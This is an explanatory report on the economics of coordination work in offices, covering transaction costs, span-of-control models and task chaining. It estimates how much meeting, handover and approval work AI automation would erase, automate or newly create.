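# How much white-collar work is coordination overhead that automation would erase

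## What coordination work is and how automation could remove it

Coordination work is the work people do because they have divided a task among themselves. It includes meetings, status updates, scheduling, handovers, checks and approvals. Economists have studied it since at least the 1930s because it helps explain why firms exist and employ managers. If AI software takes over tasks that several office workers used to share, some of their coordination work may disappear too, even though nobody built software to do it.

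At an office furniture company, for example, an analyst prepares a monthly sales report. She pulls the month's orders from a database, works out what changed and writes six pages. She emails the regional teams to ask why sales in the north fell short. A finance reviewer checks her totals and sends comments, which she answers. The head of sales approves the report. An assistant finds an hour when seven people are free, the analyst makes slides, and the seven meet and decide to cut the price of one range of desks. Somebody writes up the decision and circulates it.

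Now suppose that one tireless person, who knew everything the seven know, did the whole job alone.

| Step | If one person did everything | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the orders, work out what changed | Remains | Core |
| Ask the regions for explanations | Goes; she already knows | Coordination |
| Write the report | Shrinks to a page of notes | Mostly coordination |
| Review the totals | Looking for errors remains; comments and replies go | Both |
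| Approve the report | Goes, unless the signature is a real decision | Usually coordination |
| Book the meeting, make slides, meet | Goes | Coordination |
| Choose the price of the desks | Remains | Core |

Core work is whatever would remain. Coordination work is the rest.

### The one-person test

The table is based on whether each step would remain if one person or one system did the whole job. This test comes from organisation theory. Malone (1988), in *What is Coordination Theory?*, defined coordination as the additional information processing that several connected actors perform when pursuing a goal, beyond what a single actor with the same goal would perform.

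Whether a task counts as coordination depends on where one draws the boundary of the job. In his example of a car maker, Malone counted fabrication and assembly as production and all other communication and decision-making as coordination. By that standard the sales report is entirely coordination, since a furniture company makes its money from furniture. Malone accepted this, and wrote that coordination is in "the eye of the beholder". Here the boundary is the office process, and the result that counts is a sound decision about prices. A wider boundary gives a larger figure for coordination, so two estimates may differ because they use different boundaries.

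A person working alone also has to arrange her work. She must fetch the orders before she analyses them, and divide her day between the report and her other tasks. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), widened the definition of coordination to managing dependencies between activities, which includes this kind of sequencing. The narrower definition suits a question about headcount better, so this report counts arranging one's own work as core work.

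A single AI system may consist of many agents that pass work among themselves. Malone counted such traffic between computer processors as coordination, but no one is paid to do it, so one system can stand in for one worker when counting jobs.

### Automated, erased and new coordination

Suppose the furniture company keeps all seven people and gives them AI tools. The software finds the free hour, drafts the slides, follows up with the northern team for its explanation and writes the minutes. Every handover still happens, but people spend less time on it. This is automated coordination, where the company still needs the work but AI does it.

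Suppose instead that the head of sales puts her question to an AI system that can read the orders, the ledger and the regions' notes. She has no analyst to brief, and nobody needs slides. Comments between the analyst and the reviewer stop because neither is involved any more, not because a program now carries them. This is erased coordination, which nobody does any more because the division of labour that required it has gone.

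The head of sales also has some new work. She has to explain what she wants, decide which records the system may read, judge whether to believe its totals, and find out why a different system in finance produced a different number. Work like this, which using AI creates, is new coordination. Fortune (2026) reported in March that companies were redefining office roles around supervising AI agents, orchestrating them and giving them context, but company statements of that kind do not show how many hours the work takes.

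Automation removes some coordination and adds some, and a model by economists at MIT, Yale and Microsoft describes this trade-off fairly precisely. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) consider a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The firm bears a hand-off cost wherever work passes from one person's job to another's. If AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report as one chain, a person checks only the draft. Checking takes the same effort however many steps the AI did, but a longer chain makes the report less likely to be right. If the AI is reliable enough, the checks in the middle disappear and only the one at the end remains. The model does not settle whether firms will end up with fewer, broader jobs, because AI makes broad jobs easier to fill but also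 lowers hand-off costs, which weakens the reason to combine jobs.

An earlier generation of computers brought similar changes to offices. In the early 1980s, Ford's North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people, and managers thought new systems could cut that number by about 20 per cent. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford changed the process instead. Clerks had been matching 14 items of data across each purchase order, delivery record and supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time on cases where the papers disagreed. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. The clerk on the loading dock now checked each delivery against a shared database, and the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Staff numbers fell by 75 per cent wherever the new process ran. The three-item match is an example of automated coordination,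 and the disputes over mismatched papers, which the new process removed, count as erased coordination.

Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, is the closer parallel to the sales report. Hammer counted as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people in the handling of one application. The firm gave the whole application to a single case manager, whose computer ran an expert system (a program that supplies specialists' rules), and case managers could then handle more than twice the old volume. Hammer was a consultant promoting the method, so his cases are probably among the best ones. Thomas Davenport and Nitin Nohria were less enthusiastic in *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1994). They counted forty steps and eighty jobs at the same insurer, which shows how much such figures depend on who draws the chart, and they noted that two other people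 assisted the case manager. They also found limits to how much one role can absorb. Few people in insurance are good at both underwriting and selling policies. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, merged most of an eleven-job process into one role, but somebody still had to connect the cables in the switching centre. AI may well relax the limit on skill, but a system that writes reports would not remove that physical work.

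An insurer told Hammer that an application spent 22 days in process and received 17 minutes of actual work. Most of those 22 days were waiting, which uses no paid hours. Removing handovers can therefore shorten the delay enormously, but it cuts paid hours only by the time people spent passing work on, explaining it and asking questions about it.

The savings from automating coordination do not always last. Malone and Crowston reported on a company that used a computer conferencing system to help remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, it had created almost as many new jobs at the same grade for staff specialists, many of whom were helping to develop new computer systems. They thought that people no longer needed to pass messages could now do analysis the company would not have attempted before. They compared this with railways, which replaced carriages and then led people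 to travel more.

### What a list of automatable tasks leaves out

The usual way to estimate AI's effect on an occupation is to measure its exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known measure, as Imas recounts in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes. By that definition, about 19 per cent of American workers may see at least half of their tasks affected.

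When such a list is applied to the sales report, "Schedule meetings" rightly scores high, because it can be automated. "Discuss findings with colleagues" would probably score low, since a faster draft does not make seven people talk any faster, yet it is the step most certain to disappear if the colleagues do. "Check the AI system's totals" does not appear at all, because the list describes the job as it was before anybody used AI. The method therefore counts automated coordination but leaves out both the coordination that would be erased and the new coordination that AI would create. The first omission understates the reduction in coordination and the second overstates it, and there is no general reason to expect them to cancel.

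Imas attributes the problem to the assumption that tasks are separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on the others. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, similarly objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed items. He is responding to a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if 90 per cent of a job is automated, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies that the last tenth may grow into a better job, or the job may shrink and need fewer people. The last tenth can expand to fill the day if it is advising clients, but if it is keeping colleagues informed, it is needed only while those colleagues remain.

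Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of tasks, as well as their number, affects how much of the work AI does. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. For the same share of steps exposed to AI, it does less of the work when those steps are scattered through the process. Part of this evidence relies on task sequences that a language model generated, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners documented.

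### Derived demand, intermediate inputs and transaction costs

When a family buys a loaf of bread to eat, the purchase is final demand. When a baker buys flour to make bread for sale, the flour is an intermediate input. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, uses the term in *Intermediate inputs* for goods and services that go into producing others and are not sold in final-demand markets. The classification depends on the buyer's purpose, so the same flour is a final purchase when someone buys it to bake at home.

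A baker's demand for flour is a derived demand, meaning it exists only because the baker is producing something else. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) uses the example of house-building. Builders need plasterers because people want houses, and if people stop buying new houses, the plasterers lose work however good and cheap their plastering is. Demand for much office work and office software is derived in the same way. A furniture company, for example, pays for a meeting tool because seven people need to meet.

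In the national accounts, BEA includes business investment among final uses. Statistics Netherlands' *(Intermediate) consumption* describes the international convention that a purchase is an investment if a firm can use it in production for at least a year. A meeting tool rented by the month would therefore count as an intermediate input, while a program that the firm buys outright and keeps for five years is final demand, even though both exist for the same reason. A product can thus be counted as a final use even if nobody wanted it for its own sake.

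Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. For a homeowner with a damaged roof, they include calling roofers, comparing quotes, settling a date, inspecting the work and arguing about a leak that comes back, but not the repair itself. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991) gives a similar list for businesses and argues that firms exist because managing some work internally costs less than buying it on the market. Similar costs arise inside firms, where departments also negotiate with and inspect each other.

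### Why "overhead" is a loaded word

Only some of this work is overhead in the sense of a cost that produces nothing. Hammer describes an insurer whose regional offices regularly sent the home office reports that it filed and never used. But he also asked whether a manager's signature on a purchase request was a control mechanism or a decision point, and the two look identical on a process chart. An accountant's signature on an audit is a check on other people's work, but it is also what the bank relies on.

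The economist Luis Garicano goes further in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* (2026), arguing that meetings are mainly rituals of procedural fairness. He says people accept decisions they dislike if the process looked legitimate and somebody will bear the consequences, and an AI system cannot be sued or fired. He does not measure this, but it fits the price cut on the desks, which some regional team presumably opposed.

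His argument shows that such meetings have a purpose, but it is weaker evidence that they will survive a fall in headcount, because a company needs fair procedure among colleagues only while it has colleagues who disagree. The need to answer to outsiders is more likely to last, because banks, regulators and customers still want a person to hold responsible when the firm has shrunk to a handful of people. This work makes up the coordination floor, the coordination per worker that remains however good AI becomes.

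### The question in its parts

How much white-collar work automation would erase depends on how much coordination work there is and how closely it follows headcount. Meetings will disappear as staff shrinks to the extent that they exist because there are many colleagues, but a smaller staff will still need those that exist because there are many customers, products or rules. Some of the saved work will also be replaced by instructing and checking AI, and a forecast that leaves this out will overstate the loss of work. The net reduction affects the software market as well as jobs. For example, a supplier that charges for its meeting tool by the number of human users loses revenue when a customer's staff shrinks, even if no AI system can ever run a meeting.

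## Economic models of why organisations need coordination

### Where a firm stops growing

Markets coordinate people who have never met. When the price of desks rises, more timber and labour go into making them without anyone giving an order. Inside a company, a clerk moves from one department to another because a manager told her to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone would use managers for a job that prices already do. His answer was transaction costs. A buyer has to negotiate a contract for every exchange, whereas an employer signs one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within limits. The employer can then settle the details once she knows what she needs.

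Coase then had to explain why one firm does not run the whole economy. He thought each extra transaction costs more to organise as a firm grows, because the work becomes more varied and spread out, and managers make more mistakes about where people and equipment should go. A firm therefore stops growing when organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

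Suppose the furniture company wants a monthly report on competitors' prices. An agency charges $1,000, and finding the agency, briefing it and checking its invoices take another $150 of staff time. An employee could write the report for $1,000 in wages. If supervising her costs $90, the company does the work itself. If its managers already have so much to oversee that supervising her would cost $200, it buys from the agency.

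A company that hires staff needs supervision and meetings, and a company that buys the same work from suppliers needs briefs, contracts and invoices. The size of firms is therefore a poor guide to how much coordination work an economy contains. A technology that shrinks firms may only move office work from managers to purchasing staff.

Coase also noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. Their effect on firm size is hard to predict because it depends on which cost falls further. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant branch, which favours large firms, but also to get quotes from suppliers, which favours small ones. AI is an invention of this kind, since it can chase colleagues for late figures and compare suppliers' quotes.

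### Links between people and questions for managers

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of an IBM operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why coordination takes more work as a team grows. If everybody in a team of n people must deal with everybody else, the team has n(n − 1)/2 links. The seven people behind the sales report have 21 links, and fourteen people would have 91.

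If every pair of people on a team has to coordinate, seven people have 21 links and three people have only three, so coordination falls much faster than headcount when the team shrinks. But companies have departments and managers so that most pairs of employees never need to talk. If six people each deal only with their manager, there are six links, and the number falls roughly in line with headcount. Real offices probably lie somewhere between the two patterns.

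Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it first. Specialists produce more per hour because they practise a narrower range of tasks, but they have to fit their work to everyone else's. A firm keeps adding specialists until the gain from narrower jobs no longer covers the cost of the extra coordination.

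AI could shift this balance either way, as in the model of chained tasks. A tool that takes meeting notes lets a firm use more specialists, so the total time they spend coordinating may not fall. But if a tool lets a sales manager analyse her own data, the team gets smaller and needs less coordination.

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model of why companies need managers. In it, workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to someone who knows more, so the company does not have to teach everyone everything. Suppose a worker meets 20 problems a week and can solve 18 of them. If each of the other two takes an hour of her manager's time, a manager with a 40-hour week can look after 20 workers.

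Suppose an AI system solves one of those two problems for the workers, so the manager can look after 40 people. She could also look after 40 if AI halved the time she spends on each question. The organisation chart would look the same, but the first system erases coordination because nobody asks the question any more, while the second automates it, since the question still goes up to the manager and AI handles part of it.

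### A floor under managers' time

Alex Farach of Microsoft takes up this arithmetic and asks whether AI can keep widening a manager's team for ever. In his model, each worker uses up a share c of a manager's time. A manager's span of control, the number of people she supervises, therefore cannot exceed 1/c. As Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, sets it out, AI lowers that share as follows:

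c = f + (c0 − f) / (1 + gK)

Here c0 is the share of a manager's time that each worker takes before the firm has any AI, K is the firm's stock of AI capital, and g measures how effectively AI cuts routine coordination. f is the floor, the part AI never removes.

If each worker initially takes an eighth of a manager's time, c0 is 0.125, or five hours of a 40-hour week. With a floor of 0.04, AI can never cut that below 1.6 hours per worker.

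| gK | Span with the floor | Managers per 1,000 workers, with the floor | Span with no floor | Managers per 1,000 workers, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 125 | 8 | 125 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 82.5 | 16 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 20.6 | 48.5 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 99 | 24.5 | 40.9 | 800 | 1.3 |
| Without limit | 25 | 40 | Without limit | 0 |

The table counts only first-line managers. Farach's formula for managers at all levels gives about 143 at the start and 51 when gK is 9. By his formula for levels of hierarchy, a firm with 1,000 workers needs four levels at the start and three when gK is 9.

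With a floor, AI removes about three-fifths of first-line managers by the time gK reaches 9, and almost none after that. Without one, it removes nine-tenths by the same point and eventually all of them. When gK is only 1, however, a researcher comparing real firms could hardly tell which case applied, because the spans are 12 with a floor and 16 without. The flatter management structures that researchers have found in firms adopting AI are therefore consistent with both cases.

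Farach writes that his floors are "imposed, not measured", and the numbers in the table are only an illustration. His own simulations start with c0 at 0.3 and try common floors of 0.06 and 0.12, which cap the span at about 17 and 8. He claimed in an earlier version of his paper that adding a floor would leave his main scenarios qualitatively unchanged, but withdrew the claim in the September 2026 version because a floor changes the long-run results for managers' pay.

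The floor is easier to describe than to measure. Farach has in mind consequential decisions where work could go in quite different directions and nobody can cheaply try the alternatives first. In a newsroom, AI can draft the routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested one. If a company can cheaply test several options in parallel, the decision becomes a matter of computation and is no longer part of the floor. For example, the furniture company might try its price cut in two small towns before debating it.

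Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) as a reason to think such decisions are hard for AI. Models chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0 per cent when it would emerge only after much more work. But the benchmark covers software and research projects, and Pan and colleagues did not report how well people would have done. Training also raised the models' scores, so the result does not show that a floor is permanent.

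The floor limits spans only if it grows with the number of people a manager supervises. Suppose a finance director spends half her time answering to auditors and regulators, however many people work for her. That halves the team she can supervise at any given c, but the team can still grow without limit as c approaches zero. Much of the office work that seems irreducible, such as answering to a bank for the company's accounts, also doesn't depend on team size. Pay disputes, appraisals and disciplinary decisions do add work for each employee, but that work ends when the employee leaves.

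Farach holds the number of workers fixed, so the number of managers falls only because each worker needs less of a manager's time. If the same AI also let the company manage with 500 workers instead of 1,000, the number of first-line managers at gK = 9 would fall from 48.5 to about 24. The fall from 125 to 48.5 comes from automated coordination, and the further fall to 24 comes from erased coordination. Halving the workforce would halve the number of managers even if AI could not do any part of a manager's job.

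### When the colleagues are AI agents

In Farach's model, AI helps human managers supervise human workers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models AI agents that join firms as workers or form their own firms. It distinguishes an agent's competence, which is how well it does tasks such as coding or writing, from its coordination ability, y, which is how well it works with others. Coordination ability determines how a firm's productivity changes as the firm grows.

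In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the competence of the team as a whole. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of having more colleagues, and it drags output down as the firm grows, as long as y is below 1. Output per worker peaks where the extra gain from dividing work equals the extra cost of having more colleagues, which gives a best size of:

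1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula, so if every worker becomes twice as good at her tasks, the firm produces twice as much but has no reason to grow. Coordination ability changes the best size a great deal. The best size is 6 when coordination ability is 0.75 (the value Imas and colleagues give their coders and writers), 16.5 when it is 0.90, and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising with every worker the firm adds, so the model has no best size and one firm can take over a large market.

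Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and describe the results as scenarios. Nobody has measured y for an office, and 16.5 is not an empirical estimate.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but have a coordination ability of 0.97. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. In a team of seven she earns 2.41, because she makes six specialists more productive. Demand for her work is derived from specialists' need to work together.

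AI firms can then sell into a large market, where buyers take any quantity at a fixed price, or into a niche market, where demand is limited. The effect on coordinators depends on which of the AI's abilities improves.

| What the AI is like | AI firms | Human coordinators | Coders and writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimal AGI": matches the average person in competence and coordination | About 7 copies each | Both keep their jobs; pay falls from 2.41 to 1.30 | All keep their jobs; pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
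| "Supercompetent": better than everybody at both tasks, but y is no higher than 1 | Still about 7 copies each | Both work with AI in the large market and earn 0.48 | They work in the niche market and earn 0.39 |
| "Supercooperative": y is above 1, but no better than the best people at every task | One giant firm in the large market | Some lose their jobs | All keep their jobs |
| "ASI" (artificial superintelligence): better than everybody at both tasks, and y is above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Both lose their jobs | They keep jobs in the niche market |

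Coordinators do best relative to specialists when AI is excellent at tasks but still poor at working with others. Imas and colleagues think today's AI is roughly in that position, a claim that experiments on teams of AI agents can test. If they are right, demand for experienced managers could rise for some years and then fall quickly, so an early rise would not be evidence against a later fall.

Coordination work could also disappear because of competition from other firms. In one variation of their model, Imas and colleagues gradually raise the AI's coordination ability, y, while keeping its task skills the same, and assume that people can earn 1 elsewhere. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until y reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed only by AI undercut the human firms and all twelve lose their jobs. The coordination inside the human firms ends too, although none of them had automated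 any of it. A study that follows only firms adopting AI would miss these losses.

### How a chain of tasks removes a hand-off

Demirer and colleagues' model shows how a particular piece of coordination disappears, which the other models do not. Tasks form a chain, and a person checks only the end of a run of AI steps. A job costs the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, because the company pays for all of a worker's skills even while she is using only one. A worker who passes work to someone else also spends time on the hand-off.

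In an example from one model, a company has three tasks to do in order. They need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing work over takes 3 units of time after the first task and half a unit after the second. Using three specialists would cost 18.5, including 9.5 for hand-offs. If one person does the first two tasks and someone else does the third, the total is 18, so the company combines the first two jobs to avoid the expensive hand-off between them.

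Suppose AI now does the opening task, and the person who checks it needs a skill level of only 1. Three separate jobs would cost 10.5, and the combined version would cost 11. The company goes back to three people, which adds a hand-off. The hand-off is no longer worth avoiding because the person who spends time on it now earns less.

If AI instead does the opening and middle tasks as one chain, and a person with a skill level of 1 spends 2 units of time checking the result, the total falls to 6.5. The hand-off between those two tasks disappears because people no longer do either one. This is the clearest mechanism in any of the models by which automation erases coordination. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, Demirer and colleagues described a firm that employs several highly skilled specialists who hand work to one another, and later replaces them with one person, perhaps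 less skilled, who oversees the AI and checks its output.

A chain of AI steps can remove a human step even when people are better at it. In another example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 per cent of the time, and a person would do that step more cheaply. Yet letting AI run all three steps, and repeating them until the result passes a check, costs 15.6, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whoever does it best. The chain costs less because AI does the expensive first step reliably, and stopping for a person in the middle would mean paying for more checks or more manual work.

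This result holds only if the final check catches every mistake and a long chain is as easy to check as a short one. In the sales report, a wrong total for the north might look plausible on the last page. Somebody would then have to retrace the steps, which would add new coordination.

Demirer and colleagues also keep the list of steps fixed. Their model would treat writing six pages for colleagues as a step like any other, which AI would speed up even if no colleagues were left to read them. The model therefore includes the cost of passing work on but leaves out the documents and meetings that exist only because people pass work on, so it probably understates how much coordination a chain could erase.

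Their data show that AI tends to do neighbouring steps. They did not test whether companies have merged jobs as a result, because they thought too little time had passed for companies to redraw jobs and for workers to retrain.

### Could coordination disappear altogether?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Structural Dissolution*, make the strongest claim. They argue that AI able to handle language, images and records of behaviour can absorb the instructions, inspections and negotiations that pass between people, so that coordination becomes computation inside one system. Firms would keep their buildings, employees and legal status but would matter mainly as sources of data. According to Li and Zhao, economists since Coase have asked whether coordination should take place in firms or in markets, but have taken for granted that separate people must always coordinate somehow, which the paper calls the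 "coordination permanence assumption".

Part of this follows from the one-person test. If one system does the work of seven people, the communication between those seven is no longer needed. But the test concerns people who share a goal and lack each other's information. Customers, suppliers, owners and employees also have different interests, and even a system that knew everything would still have to settle what each gets.

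Li and Zhao's own proposal runs into this problem. They accept that some organisation must take over from the dissolved firms and markets, and they propose regional public bodies that would pool data from competing companies, stay neutral between them and share revenue with the experts who contribute. These bodies would need to do a great deal of coordination. Li and Zhao's argument works better as a description of what could happen inside a single process than as a forecast for a whole economy.

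Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect coordination to survive in a cheaper form, between much smaller firms. In their account, a user tells an AI interface what she wants, and a standard protocol passes the request to specialised AI agents from many small suppliers. Twenty suppliers would need 190 links to connect directly to one another, but only 20 to connect through a shared protocol. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the answer.

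Klein and Wieczorek recognise that whether their model works depends on how much checking it needs. If a company can reuse tests, routine checking grows more slowly than the number of suppliers on a task. But when suppliers' results must agree, checking grows with the square of that number, so four times as many suppliers could mean sixteen times as much checking. They therefore expect the model to suit research, analysis and written content, and to fail for a bank's core ledgers.

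Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do the work behind transaction costs very cheaply. They predict "significant shifts" in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but do not commit to predicting smaller firms. People nevertheless often cite them for the idea that cheap contracting will break up firms.

Shahidi and colleagues also describe work that easier transactions would create. If AI makes it almost effortless to write a tailored job application, employers receive far more of them and spend longer sorting them. Platforms would need ways to tell people from software, and perhaps fees to discourage spam. Some of this would be new coordination work, done by office staff at companies that never chose to use AI.

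The coordination floor is a problem for all three positions. *Structural Dissolution* needs the floor to be zero, but any decision that a person must answer for keeps at least one relationship between people in place. *The Headless Firm* does not need a floor of zero, and Klein and Wieczorek accept that approvals and liability will remain. But splitting a company into small suppliers multiplies some of these duties, because each supplier needs somebody to answer for its work and the buyer needs somebody to accept it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar point about buying in general: a company may have to defend an output that it obtained cheaply from someone else's AI. Duties that each firm must perform once favour fewer, larger firms, and cheap contracting alone does not reduce them. The effect of cheap contracting on the market for jobs therefore depends on how much of this accountability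 outside parties insist on.

The floor matters for the giant AI firm too. In Imas and colleagues' model, which leaves out accountability, coordinators lose their jobs because AI coordinates better for less money. If each AI agent needed 4% of an accountable person's time, a firm with 10,000 agents would need 400 such people, and coordination would be a large occupation. If people had to be accountable only for a few dozen important decisions a year, a handful of them would be enough. Farach notes that supervising AI agents might not work like supervising people and would need a separate test.

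### Why the models disagree about firm size

Klein and Wieczorek expect smaller firms, at least in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect a tendency towards larger ones. They argue that AI agents improve with data and that a firm can copy every improvement across all its agents, so costs fall as the firm grows. Cheaper coordination would also let one firm operate in many industries. In Imas and colleagues' model, firms shrink for a while as managers do more with AI agents, jump to an enormous size once AI coordinates well enough, and then shrink again as fewer agents are needed to supply the market. Smaller firms in the next few years would fit both this model and *The Headless Firm*.

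Most of the disagreement comes from how the models treat the two costs in Coase's footnote. Klein and Wieczorek assume that AI cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders more than the cost of running a large organisation, and they admit that cheaper internal coordination alone would favour larger firms. Imas and colleagues model improvements inside the firm and leave out the cost of buying from others. Farach takes the workforce as given, so his model makes no predictions about firm size. Deciding between these models would require measuring both costs before and after a group of firms adopted AI, which no one has yet done.

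The models also measure size differently. Coase counted the transactions that a firm organises, while Imas and colleagues count workers, whether human or AI. A company with 10,000 AI agents and 30 employees is very large by their measure but small in employment statistics. The relevant measure for office work is the number of people, and a few very large AI firms could employ as few people as a large number of tiny ones.

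However, the two outcomes would leave different kinds of work. Tiny firms would still need to find each other, agree terms, check deliveries and pay invoices, because the work is divided between them. AI may do most of this coordination, but it would still have to be done, and somebody would have to buy the software for it. Inside one giant AI firm, much of this coordination would disappear, along with the demand for that software.

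## How automating tasks changes the demand for supporting work

### A firm of 100 workers

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, with 60 full-time jobs' worth of core work and 40 of coordination. These figures are hours converted into full-time jobs, since most office workers do some of each. AI then takes over half of the core work, leaving enough for 30 people, but none of the coordination. Output stays the same. The number of people the firm still needs depends on why it had the 40 coordination jobs.

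If coordination is proportional to headcount, halving the number of core workers halves the coordination, so 20 coordination jobs remain and the firm employs 50 people. If it is proportional to the number of links between people, half as many people have about a quarter of the links, so 10 coordination jobs remain and the firm employs 40. If it depends on how many projects the firm runs, all 40 coordination jobs remain and the firm employs 70.

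Counting only the automated tasks gives 70 remaining jobs in every case, because AI took over 30 jobs' worth of tasks. That estimate is right only when coordination depends on the number of projects. In the proportional case, the drop in coordination work eliminates another 20 jobs. When coordination depends on the number of links, the drop eliminates another 30.

The firm eliminates coordination work only if it employs fewer people. If AI halves everyone's core work but all 60 core workers stay, they still have to keep each other informed, and the firm still has 40 jobs' worth of coordination. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which a firm uses AI within its existing jobs, from a long run, in which it also redesigns the jobs. Coordination work should therefore fall later than the automation that causes the drop, and studies of the first years of AI adoption will tend to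 miss it.

Somebody also has to instruct the AI and check its work. If that takes one hour for every six hours of core work that AI took over, the firm needs five more people, for a total of 55 in the proportional case. If it takes two hours for every three, the firm needs 20 more people, which brings the total back to 70.

### How closely coordination follows headcount

All three cases fit one formula:

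C = k × L^b

L is the number of core workers and C is the number of coordination workers. The constant k sets how much coordination a firm of a given size needs, and the exponent b sets how fast coordination changes with the number of core workers.

| b | What coordination depends on | Examples | Coordination jobs left | Total jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customers, products, projects or rules | Preparing for an audit, reporting to a client | 40 | 70 |
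| 1 | The number of people | Appraisals, a weekly talk with a manager | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | The number of pairs of people | Everybody clearing changes with everybody else | 10 | 40 |

AI can also do some of the coordination, which lowers k. If b is 1 and AI halves k, the firm ends up with 40 people, 10 of them coordination workers, the same as if b were 2 and AI did no coordination. It is therefore impossible to tell from total headcount whether AI took over coordination work or the firm needed less of it. The coordination floor limits how far k can fall, but it doesn't stop L from falling.

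Exposure measures already give some idea of how much core work AI could take over. In the example, the same answer to that question leads to anything from 40 to 70 jobs, depending only on b, so b is the number to measure. In principle this needs only two observations of one firm:

b = ln(C₁/C₀) / ln(L₁/L₀)

If core staff fall from 60 to 45 and coordination falls from 40 full-time jobs to 32, b is about 0.78. This estimate assumes the firm automated no coordination while core staff fell. If it did, the formula counts the automated work as coordination erased by the fall in core staff and overstates b.

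The nearest evidence compares organisations of different sizes. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of managers rises in proportion to total staff raised to the power of 0.91 in Norwegian companies, 0.94 in federal agencies and 0.72 in Korean companies. With those exponents, the firm in the example would have about 52, 51 and 57 people respectively, all fairly close to the proportional case.

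Yang and colleagues also explain why b might differ between small and large firms. In their model, the number of managers grows with the square of the number of workers until the organisation divides people into separate units, and in proportion to the number of workers after that. Coordination work might therefore shrink faster in a start-up without departments than in a large company when each cuts staff.

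The exponents are probably too high to apply to automation, because a small Norwegian company has fewer customers and products than a large one as well as fewer staff, while a firm that automates half its core work has fewer staff but the same customers. The figures also count only managers, so they leave out the hours that everyone else spends in meetings.

Most firms will have all three kinds. Suppose that 10 of the 40 coordination workers serve projects, 25 do work proportional to headcount, and 5 deal with links between pairs. When core work halves, these groups shrink to 10, 12.5 and 1.25, or about 24 in total, so b is 0.75. When core work halves again, the total falls to about 17, and b over that step is only 0.52, because work that doesn't depend on headcount makes up a growing share of what is left. A forecaster who measured b during a first round of job cuts and applied it to much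 deeper ones would predict too many losses.

### If customers buy more

So far the firm's output has stayed the same, but in the proportional case 50 people now make what 100 made, so the labour cost of each unit has halved. Suppose labour is the firm's only cost and competition makes the price fall by the same proportion. With a price elasticity of demand of 1, customers spend the same total amount, so they buy twice as much. The firm needs 100 workers again, 60 in core work and 40 in coordination. Coordination work returns to its original level because there are as many people to coordinate as before.

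With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 41 per cent and the firm employs 71 people. With an elasticity of 1.5, output rises by 183 per cent and it employs 141. (For a change this large the percentages compound, so halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of the elasticity.)

The calculation is slightly harder for the other values of b, because the coordination cost of each unit changes as the firm grows, so price and firm size have to be solved for together.

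| Price elasticity of demand | Jobs if b = 0 | Jobs if b = 1 | Jobs if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra sales) | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 71 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 158 | 141 | 135 |

So b matters most when customers buy little more at a lower price. When the elasticity of demand is 1, b makes no difference to the number of jobs, because customers spend the same amount and all of that money goes to wages. The table assumes that one firm serves the whole market. If b is 2, a growing firm might produce more by splitting. In an example from Imas and colleagues, twelve specialists produce 165.3 units as two firms of six and 158.9 as one firm of twelve.

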